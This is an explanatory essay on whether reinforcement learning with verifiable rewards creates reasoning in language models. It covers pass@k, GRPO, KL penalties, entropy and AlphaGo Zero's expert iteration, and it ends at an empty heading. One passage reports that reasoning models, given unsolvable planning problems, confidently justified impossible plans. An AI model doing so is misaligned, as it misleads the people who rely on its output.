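# Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability? Search during training and what it leaves in a model's weights

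## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict what comes next at each point in a very large body of writing. Since 2024, developers have added another training stage for models meant to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a computer program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made the method famous. Models trained this way are now called reasoning models.

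Researchers agree that these models solve more problems. They disagree about why. On one popular account, the trial and error of training is a search, the reasoning ability comes out of that search, and the weights (the billions of numbers that fix how the network responds) keep what the search found. The account bundles together four claims:

1. Sampling attempts during training is a search through possible solutions.
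2. Reward decides which of those solutions become common.
3. Training stores the outcome in the weights, where it stays after training stops.
4. The ability to reason comes from this process and not from pretraining.

Evidence for one of these ideas can leave the others unsettled. Most of the dispute is about whether pretraining had already supplied every piece of reasoning that the search finds. A critic can hold that it had, while accepting that training involves a search, that reward selects among the results and that the weights keep the outcome.

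### One multiplication, eight attempts

Take a model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, which researchers call the base model, and ask it for 17 × 24. The model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw picks one. Because of the draw, the same model can answer the same question in eight different ways. Suppose that eight attempts come out like this (the figures are only an illustration):

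| Solution path | Attempts | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; add them | 1 | 408 | 1 |
| 17 × 25 = 425; take away 17 | 1 | 408 | 1 |
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; add them | 3 | 398 | 0 |
| 20 × 24 = 480; take away 3 | 2 | 477 | 0 |
| No working, just an answer | 1 | 418 | 0 |

A solution path is one complete written attempt, from the first step to the final answer. The model, seen as a rule that gives each possible path a probability, is a policy, and mathematicians write it π. The probability of a path y for a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

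π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In the table, half of the attempts begin by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, and a quarter of those get 17 × 4 right. If these fractions match the model's probabilities and the model always gets the final addition right, the path in the top row has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8.

The rewards in the last column come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer. Here it compares the answer with 408 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it would run tests on the code. Training aims to find weights θ that maximize the expected reward J(θ), which is the verifier's average output over the training problems and the model's own attempts at them (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). This kind of training is called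 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", according to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook. That name would not have fitted code, where a test can confirm a solution even though there is no single right one.

In the example, training changes the weights so that the two paths ending in 408 become more probable and the rest become less probable. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a path that reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out would earn the same reward as one with no errors.

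When training ends, the developers freeze the weights. If somebody later asks the model for 36 × 18, the reply depends on those weights, the text so far and the random draws used in sampling. The conversation does not change the weights.

### In what sense sampling is a search

Here, a search generates candidates, tests them and uses the results to decide where to look next. Tree search does this within a single problem. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes how a program that can score partial solutions can drop low-scoring branches and return to a promising point without rewriting the earlier steps. On 17 × 24, such a program would discard the incorrect step "17 × 4 = 58" and keep "17 × 20 = 340".

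RLVR in its plain form does none of this. Every attempt starts from the problem and runs to the end, and an early mistake in one attempt doesn't help the others in the same round avoid it. Results carry over only between rounds, after training has updated the weights and the changed policy tries more of what worked. This does seem to count as search, though a slow and rather loose kind. The RLHF Book similarly says that the method lets models "lightly search over behavior space".

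A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Yue and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch, and with programs that learned Atari video games. They argue that a language model could not learn this way, because random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes the search feasible by concentrating probability on sensible text, but it also limits how far the search can reach. Attempts that differ greatly from what the pretrained model was likely to write usually fail, so training shifts probability back toward the kind of text it was already likely to write.

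Developers run into this limit in practice. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, or solves it every time, all the attempts get the same score and training has no basis for favoring one over another. The RLHF Book reports that many teams therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, which they estimate by sampling, say, 16 attempts at each. Reasoning seems unlikely to originate in a search that works mostly on problems the starting model already solves at least one time in five. This objection isn't decisive, though, because practice on those problems might enable the model to solve harder ones.

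### Why ordinary accuracy cannot settle the question

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After training, the model always solves five of the problems but never solves the other five. Training has raised its accuracy from 10% to 50%, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve with repeated attempts. With fifty attempts at each problem, the base model would have had a 95% chance of solving all ten, while the trained model would still solve only five.

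Accuracy could also rise from 10% to 50% because the trained model solves problems that the base model could not. A claim about new abilities concerns whether a model can solve a problem at all, and accuracy doesn't separate that from how often it succeeds.

Researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

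Nobody knows p, and making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. The usual remedy, which Yue and colleagues take from earlier work on code generation, is to make a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. In the multiplication example n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 4 there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these groups consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79, for a model whose accuracy on the problem is 0.25.

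The formula with the combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true pass@k, because every group of four among the eight attempts is itself a fair sample of four attempts. Putting the observed rate c/n in place of p is simpler, but the resulting estimate is too low on average. In this example it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68.

With k in the hundreds, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts. The number has to be stated because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. The support of a policy is the set of paths to which it gives more than zero probability, so strictly speaking, the base model's support already contains every solution to every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical k, even tokens picked at random would hit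 on a correct path. "Support" is therefore useful only if it means the paths that a model can produce in a feasible number of attempts, and someone has to choose what number counts as feasible.

Zero successes also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule to estimate how high the true success rate could be. If 128 attempts all fail, the rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/128, or 2.3%. The model could therefore still succeed once in a few hundred tries.

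Lucky guesses, by contrast, can make a model seem better at reasoning than it is. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition often used to test these models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because a guess is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read some of the successful paths to check whether the reasoning was sound.

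### Three things that could end up in the weights

People often say that training "distils" a search into the weights. Strictly, distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of something else, such as a search procedure or a stronger model, but in RLVR the model learns from its own attempts. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe a two-step loop in which the model generates attempts that are weighted by success, and is then selectively fine-tuned on its own output. Used loosely, "distilling a search into the weights" can mean at least three different things.

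Search during training can leave stored results in a model's weights. After "17 × 4 =", the base model in the example writes 68 a quarter of the time, and the trained model might write it 95% of the time. No search takes place when somebody uses the trained model. The search happened during training, and its only remaining effect is a higher probability of writing 68 at that point in the text.

It can also mean a stored procedure. The trained model might write 58, add up to 398, then write that this looks too small, redo the multiplication and arrive at 408. Here the weights store a procedure of trying, checking and going back, and the model carries out a new search, in writing, for each problem. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts such models' sentences into categories. These include confirming a result, planning the next step and self-checking, for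 which the typical example is "Wait, hold on, is that correct?"

Search can also mean look-ahead inside the network, with no text at all. Before writing its first token, the network might in effect compare several ways of splitting up the multiplication and choose one that leads to a solution. A standard language model runs one pass through its layers for each token, so any such look-ahead has to fit within a fixed amount of computation. To establish that it happens, a researcher would have to examine the network's internal activity, because stored results would also produce better answers.

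Tests can distinguish these possibilities. If a trained model has to answer at once, without written working, it can't carry out a stored procedure, but it should still be able to give short answers from stored results. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, a stored procedure may have the advantage, because a general habit of checking might still help, while improved odds for particular steps probably would not.

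Reading a model's written working is a weaker test of reasoning than it seems. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, reports experiments with networks they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of A* (a classical search algorithm) solving it, and the resulting path. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether the search records that the trained network wrote were valid. The validity of a record was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct. The team then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Networks trained entirely on these swapped records still found correct paths at a high rate, and accuracy dipped only when correct and swapped records were mixed. Further reinforcement learning raised accuracy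 again, but the records stayed almost entirely invalid.

So a network can write something that looks like a search, and then a right answer, without the apparent search producing the answer. These networks imitated an artificial format, however, and a large model that writes out a multiplication again may well benefit from doing so. The maze experiments show that we can't infer that checking solved a problem just because the text contains checking.

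### Who holds which view

The hopeful view of RLVR rests on an analogy with games. Go and Atari programs found strategies by themselves and surpassed human players, so RLVR should let language models find new ways to reason. Yue and colleagues describe this belief as widespread and link it to DeepSeek's report on R1. The supposed discoveries include enumerating cases, reflecting on one's own work and refining an answer in stages. Yue and colleagues reject this view. They compared base and trained models over many attempts and concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce reasoning paths the base model could already produce, but adds no new ones. The title of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* states a related position, that pretraining supplies the skills and later training teaches when to use them.

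Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, on grounds that a sceptic could largely accept. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that had looked impossible, even though it has learned no new step.

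To test this, they trained models from three families on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations, which had not appeared in training. The success rate on chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward and so will improve a common skill even if a rare one gets worse.

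Wang and colleagues count solving the five-step problem as a new ability, because on their definition a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling lacks the ability. But the result depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024, so the same model's ability will usually look new with the smaller budget and old with the larger one. A good part of the dispute is about how many failed attempts should count as lacking an ability. Experiments can't settle that, but they can show how low the base model's success rate was, which is more useful to know.

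Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, gives an account that fits neither camp neatly. He and his colleagues start from an old design in artificial intelligence called generate and test, in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them. In RLVR the base model generates and the verifier tests. Training then makes the model favour solutions that passed, so that it will "partially compile the verification signal into generation". In computing, to compile is to do work in advance so that a program need not repeat it each time it runs. On this account, training turns reasoning into retrieval, because the model comes to produce directly what it once reached only through many guesses and an outside check. This process must be repeated because problems can always get larger, and a model trained on multiplications of a certain length soon loses its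 ability to guess well on longer ones. The base model must also sometimes succeed within a feasible number of guesses, or the verifier has no correct solutions to select.

On this account, training does search among candidates, select from them and store the results in the weights. The ability has two sources, because the candidates come from pretraining and the knowledge of which ones are right comes from the verifier. The account also predicts that if the weights hold only the results of past checks, the trained model will guess better but contain no reliable checker.

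The group's tests on planning problems fit that prediction fairly well. In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in stacking blocks, R1 solved 97% of 600 problems, while the best of five older models without this training solved 63%. The researchers then disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions. R1's score fell to 43%, a drop that a model with a general planning procedure should not show. But the older models solved at most 5 of the 600 disguised problems, so R1 had gained some ability that did not depend on familiar names. The comparison leaves out R1's own base model, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. When the researchers posed problems that had no solution, the reasoning models often produced an impossible plan anyway and confidently justified it. OpenAI's o1 became more accurate when an external verifier checked its plans and it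 could try again.

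## How a reward changes the odds of each solution path

Suppose a base model can solve a problem in two ways. It writes correct path A with probability 0.04 and correct path B with probability 0.01, and all its other attempts fail, so its success rate is 0.05. These illustrative figures are enough to work out how each part of training changes the probabilities of A and B.

A round of training begins with a group of attempts at the same problem, commonly 16. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses that size. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of the 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. About 41% of groups contain A but not B, 8% contain B but not A, and 7% contain both. If the success rate were 0.001 instead, only 1.6% of groups would contain a success, and the model would need about a thousand attempts, on average,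 to get one.

### From a verdict to an update

The success rate J is the sum, over all paths y, of the path's probability π(y) times its reward R(y). To raise J, training needs its gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The second form follows because ∇log π equals ∇π/π. A sum weighted by π(y) is an average over the model's own attempts, so a program can estimate it by sampling, without listing every path. This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the classic algorithm built on it, dates from 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out how close it is to supervised fine-tuning. When an attempt earns a reward of 1, the update is the same as fine-tuning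 on that attempt as a written example.

In this plain form, failures have no direct effect. Most current methods first subtract a baseline from every reward, so that failures push their own paths down. Subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. It does make the estimate less noisy. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, uses the group's own mean as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

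advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With 1 success in 16 attempts, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With 8 successes in 16, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success therefore counts almost four times as much as a success when half the attempts succeed. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

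GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage, including the tokens of a wrong step in a lucky success. Averaging over the group partly corrects for this. In the previous section, two of the eight attempts at 17 × 24 were correct, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The opening "17 × 20 = 340" appeared in one success and three failures, so the pushes up and down on it cancel. The correct step "17 × 4 = 68" gets one push up, and the incorrect "17 × 4 = 58" gets three pushes down. A reward for the final answer alone can therefore single out a faulty step, provided that the model sometimes gets the step right and sometimes wrong.

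### What the algorithms optimize

There are many variants of this procedure, and their inventors often present them as significant improvements. Davis and Recht show that, when the reward is only ever 0 or 1, several popular ones differ less than they seem to. Each of them raises some increasing function of the success rate on each problem, averaged over the problems. The choice of function decides how much weight a problem gets at a given success rate:

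| Algorithm | Function it raises | Weight of a problem | Weight at 5% success, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | J | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct attempts only | log J | 1/J | 10 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √J | 1/√(J(1 − J)) | 2.3 |

The last two rows describe an ideal case with very large groups. With groups of 16, the GRPO weight on a problem can't go above 3.87, however hard the problem is.

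On a single problem, all three functions reach their maximum at J = 1. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to J itself, and they compare the debate between GRPO and REINFORCE to an argument over which of two standard loss functions is better for classification. They also argue that no version of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

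J also adds the probabilities of A and B together. A model that always writes A has J = 1, and so does a model that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy, because infinitely many policies reach the maximum. How much of B remains must therefore depend on something other than the reward.

### The optimum under a penalty for leaving the base model

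One candidate is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. With π₀ for the base model and π for the trained one,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over the trained model's attempts, of the logarithm of each attempt's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every attempt, and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes J − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where the developers choose β. A large β keeps the trained model close to the base model.

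We can find the best policy for this objective exactly, if we suppose for the moment that the network could represent any policy at all. Writing everything as one sum gives

J − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^{R(y)/β}) )

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^{R(y)/β} over all paths, and define a new policy π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^{R(y)/β} / Z. The right-hand side is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second does least harm when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π = π\*. So the optimum is

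new probability ∝ old probability × e^{reward/β}

With β = 0.5, a success multiplies a path's weight by e², or 7.39, and a failure leaves it unchanged. The correct paths' total weight becomes 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37, the failures' total stays at 0.95, and dividing 0.37 by the sum of the two gives a success rate of 28%. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and the success rate is 89%. A and B get the same factor, so A stays four times as likely as B.

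The optimum is 89% because going on to 100% would add 0.11 to the reward but 0.14 to the penalty. The same β gives quite different results on other problems, since the result depends on how often the base model already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% needs a β of 0.23 when the base model's success rate is 10%, and 0.45 when it is 50%.

As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its failures removed, which in our example means A 80% of the time and B 20%. Anyone with the verifier could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the base model and discarding failed attempts, which would take about twenty attempts per success. For a single problem considered by itself, then, this ideal form of training removes the need for repeated guessing but adds no solution. Kambhampati's idea that training compiles the verifier's signal into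 the generator describes this case well.

### Paths the base model cannot reach

A path with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability at the optimum, because any factor times zero is zero. This is the core of the argument that reinforcement learning cannot create reasoning, though almost no path has a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the base model's only correct path has a probability of one in a billion. With β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies that probability by at most 148, so the path remains extremely unlikely. With β = 0.048, the optimum would in principle give the path about even odds. Training would never reach that optimum, because the model would write about a billion attempts before its first reward. Reducing or removing the penalty wouldn't solve this sampling problem.

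Outside information can help a model find useful solution paths. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a copy of the model the right answer to a problem and ask it to reason its way there. They keep the reasoning that reaches the answer, then train the model, without the hint, to match the predictions of the copy that can see this reasoning. On a set of chemistry questions, ten hours of this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, from 41.5% to 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. The model still writes all of the reasoning, so it could evidently produce useful paths that it seldom found unaided. But unlike in plain trial and error, the answer is used to guide the search as well as to check the result.

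### Why practice narrows more than the formula

At the penalized optimum, A is still four times as likely as B. Real training tends to favor A more strongly, for several reasons, one of which appears even in a very simple model.

Give every whole path y its own adjustable score z(y), and let its probability be e^{z(y)} divided by the sum of the same expression over all paths. Mathematicians call this rule a softmax, and language models use it to choose each token. The gradient of J with respect to one score works out as

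∂J/∂z(y) = π(y) (R(y) − J)

The second factor is the path's advantage over the average. The first is there because training can only push a path when the model writes it, and the model writes a common path more often. If pA and pB are the current probabilities of the two correct paths, A's score therefore rises at the rate pA(1 − J) and B's at pB(1 − J). The logarithm of the ratio pA/pB is just the difference between their scores, so it grows at the rate

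(pA − pB)(1 − J)

At the start this is 0.03 × 0.95, or 0.0285. It stays positive as long as A is the more common path and the model still sometimes fails. Both paths are always correct and receive the same reward from the verifier, but A's lead grows because A was already more common.

The plain-gradient rows below come from running these equations forward with no penalty and with all failures treated as a single option. The other rows show the penalized optimum at the same success rates, for comparison.

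| Policy | Success rate | Path A | Path B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 4% | 1% | 4 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 0.5 | 28% | 22.4% | 5.6% | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 28% | 25.2% | 2.8% | 9 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 0.2 | 89% | 70.9% | 17.7% | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 89% | 86.3% | 2.4% | 36 |

Under the plain gradient, B rises to about 3.4% as the success rate passes one half, then falls as A takes over. A's lead would be larger if the failures were spread over many different paths, as they would be in a real model. Switching algorithms doesn't help in this model because, for a single problem, the functions in Davis and Recht's analysis change how fast the scores move but not the route they take. The table therefore holds for all three.

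These calculations use exact averages, but real training uses small samples. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. The formula then gives no drift, but a group may contain A and not B simply by luck. The update puts A slightly ahead, and under the formula that lead grows from then on. Over thousands of updates, one of several equally good solutions can come to dominate by chance.

Clipping, a standard way to keep training stable, can add to the narrowing. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, and once a rewarded token's probability has grown by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, clipping stops that token from contributing further. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore gain only 0.002 before reaching the limit, while one at 0.5 can gain 0.1. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*,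 raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and found that the model's choices became more varied during training instead of narrowing. When they removed clipping altogether, the choices still narrowed, though less than under the usual setting, so clipping is only part of the cause.

The penalty protects B only weakly. If two policies always succeed, but one keeps A and B at four to one and the other writes only A, their divergences from the base model are log 20 and log 25. With β = 0.2, dropping B raises the penalty by 0.045, which is less than the reward from a five-point gain in success. Many developers also leave the penalty out. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the ground that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive.

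Dymetman argues that a weak penalty can make things worse when the network can't represent the ideal policy. A model can easily memorize one correct path, but to keep all the correct paths in their old proportions, it has to coordinate the probabilities at every branch. He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 sequences pass. The model chooses its last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot directly copy the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences, 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the ideal policy would give about half its probability to the six accepted sequences that contain two different symbols. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A large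 language model can look back at everything it has written, so it doesn't share the toy model's specific limitation, but no network of fixed size can match every possible target.

### Falling entropy and rising reward

Nobody can list all the paths in a real model and track their ratios, so researchers measure entropy instead. At each position in the text, entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token, and researchers average it over many positions. Entropy is 0 if the model always writes the same token and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two.

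Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it during training and found a close link with accuracy. They trained eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at the start and went on falling toward zero while accuracy rose. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. An equation with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

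R = −a e^H + b

With constants fitted to the first 36 updates, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. Setting the entropy H to zero gives a maximum accuracy of b − a, which suggests that training raises accuracy by reducing the variety of the model's outputs and stops improving the model when no variety is left.

Their explanation resembles the derivation for A and B. Entropy falls when a likely token earns a positive advantage or an unlikely one earns a negative advantage, and it rises when those signs are reversed. The overall change depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, which Cui and colleagues found was positive through most of training. The models' most likely choices were usually the ones that worked. This would be expected if pretraining had already supplied decent solutions, but it also means that training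 seldom strongly reinforced anything unusual.

The equation describes training without adjustments to preserve entropy, and its ceiling is not inevitable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and added a bonus for variety whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped early and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination kept rising and ended above that of an ordinary run. Cui and colleagues also improved on their own baseline by restraining the few tokens that contributed most to the covariance. In the results published with verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in an open-source training library, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 over seven mathematics tests, against 45.8 with ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points.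 Other researchers build variety into the reward itself.

Low entropy also does not go with high accuracy on every test. In Jin and colleagues' runs, which trained only on mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a programming test but weak on most mathematics tests, and slightly positive on some. Training in these runs also raised the average token probability in both wrong and right answers and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

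Entropy is an imperfect measure of what happened to path B. If training only removed thousands of different failing paths, entropy would fall even though every correct path became more likely. Narrowing is harmful when the model loses correct paths, which lowers its coverage over many attempts. Researchers have measured such losses in some trained models.

### Where the model of separate paths fails

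A neural network uses the same weights to produce every token of every solution to every problem, so an update meant to change one path's score also changes the scores of other paths. The calculations so far leave out this effect by treating each path's score as separately adjustable.

For a small update we can say by how much. Suppose training rewards path y₁ on problem x₁ with advantage A and step size η. The log-probability of another path y₂, on a different problem x₂, changes by about

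η A × ∇log π(y₁ | x₁) · ∇log π(y₂ | x₂)

The dot denotes the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. If each path had its own score, the product would be zero for any two different problems. In a network, it is probably positive when the two solutions use the same step in similar contexts. Rewarding the model for writing "17 × 4 = 68" while solving 17 × 24 should also help it solve 17 × 34, even if it has never solved that problem.

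This weakens the argument about support. Under the penalized optimum, the path probabilities stay exactly the same on a problem the model never solves, because every path gets the same factor. A real network's behavior on that problem will still change as a side effect of what it learns from other problems. In Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, when the success rate on each step is 30%, only about 4% of groups of 16 attempts contain a full solution, so the problem itself provides very little training signal. If practice on single steps raises that rate to 70%, about 95% of groups contain one, and the problem becomes useful for training even though the practice never included it.

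The narrowing argument weakens in the same way. If A and B have most of their steps in common, rewarding A raises B too, and B's odds relative to A may stay the same or even improve. But the product of the gradients can also be negative, and then success on one problem makes another harder. Wang and colleagues did find skills that got worse during training. Researchers can't work out which effect is stronger from the mathematics of separate paths, because it depends on how a particular network represents its problems. They have to find out by experiment.

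## AlphaGo Zero: tree search copied into a network

AlphaGo Zero plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Earlier versions of AlphaGo were first trained on thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 100 games to 0.

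AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a search that created an ability and left much of it in a network's weights. The network started with random weights and played random moves, so pretraining can't have supplied the skill. But the search used to train it is a different and stronger kind than the one in RLVR.

### The training loop

Given a board position, the network returns a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v, which predicts the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the most probable move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

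Each simulation walks down the tree of positions that the search has explored so far. At every position it takes the move with the highest Q(a) + U(a), where

U(a) = k × p(a) × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after move a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken that move, and k is a constant. U(a) starts out large for moves to which the network assigns high probability, and shrinks as the search visits them. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in Q for every move that led there.

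Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, that k = 1, and that every visit to A or B returns a value of 0.1 while every visit to C returns 0.6. A and B take roughly the first 30 simulations. By then U(C) has grown enough for the search to try C. Because C returns a higher value, the search then favors it, and after 1,600 simulations C has about 95% of the visits, even though the network's weights haven't changed and it still gives C a probability of 5%.

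The shares of visits form a new policy, q(a), which is usually much stronger than p(a). In training, the program uses the search to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize

loss = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term improves the forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when p equals q, so it trains the network to give immediately the probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The third, with a small constant c, discourages large weights. (The paper writes π for the search probabilities q.)

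The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games, which improves the search and gives the network better moves to copy. Each round consisted of 25,000 games. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

This search still depends on the network's probabilities. If the network gave a winning move a probability of one in a million, U for that move would reach only 0.00004 after 1,600 simulations, and the search would probably never try it. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the first move of each search.

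AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer some variations that were new to them. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was late to learn how to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. This may be because a ladder can cross the whole board, so a player has to look many moves ahead to see how it ends.

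### Expert iteration

Another team had arrived at the same method independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it expert iteration. It alternates between two steps:

1. Policy improvement: a slow expert, usually a tree search guided by the current network, finds better moves than the network would choose by itself.
2. Distillation: a fast apprentice, the network, learns to reproduce the expert's choices, and then guides a new and stronger expert.

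The search works on one position at a time, and the network has to generalize from the searched positions to all the others.

Anthony and colleagues tested both steps on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network to guide it. They trained a network on the expert's choices, then had the network, using no search, play against the expert. The network won 87 of 162 games, so with its weights alone it played about as well as the expert.

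The network then guided the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, although it ran at half the speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search would have raised its win rate to only 56%. Distillation had made the network as strong as the plain search, and guiding the search with the network made the search stronger than the network again.

The network's strength also depends on what it copies from the search. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search finally chose and another on the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The visit shares show which alternatives came close, so the network learns in which positions a mistake would do more harm.

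### What search still adds after training

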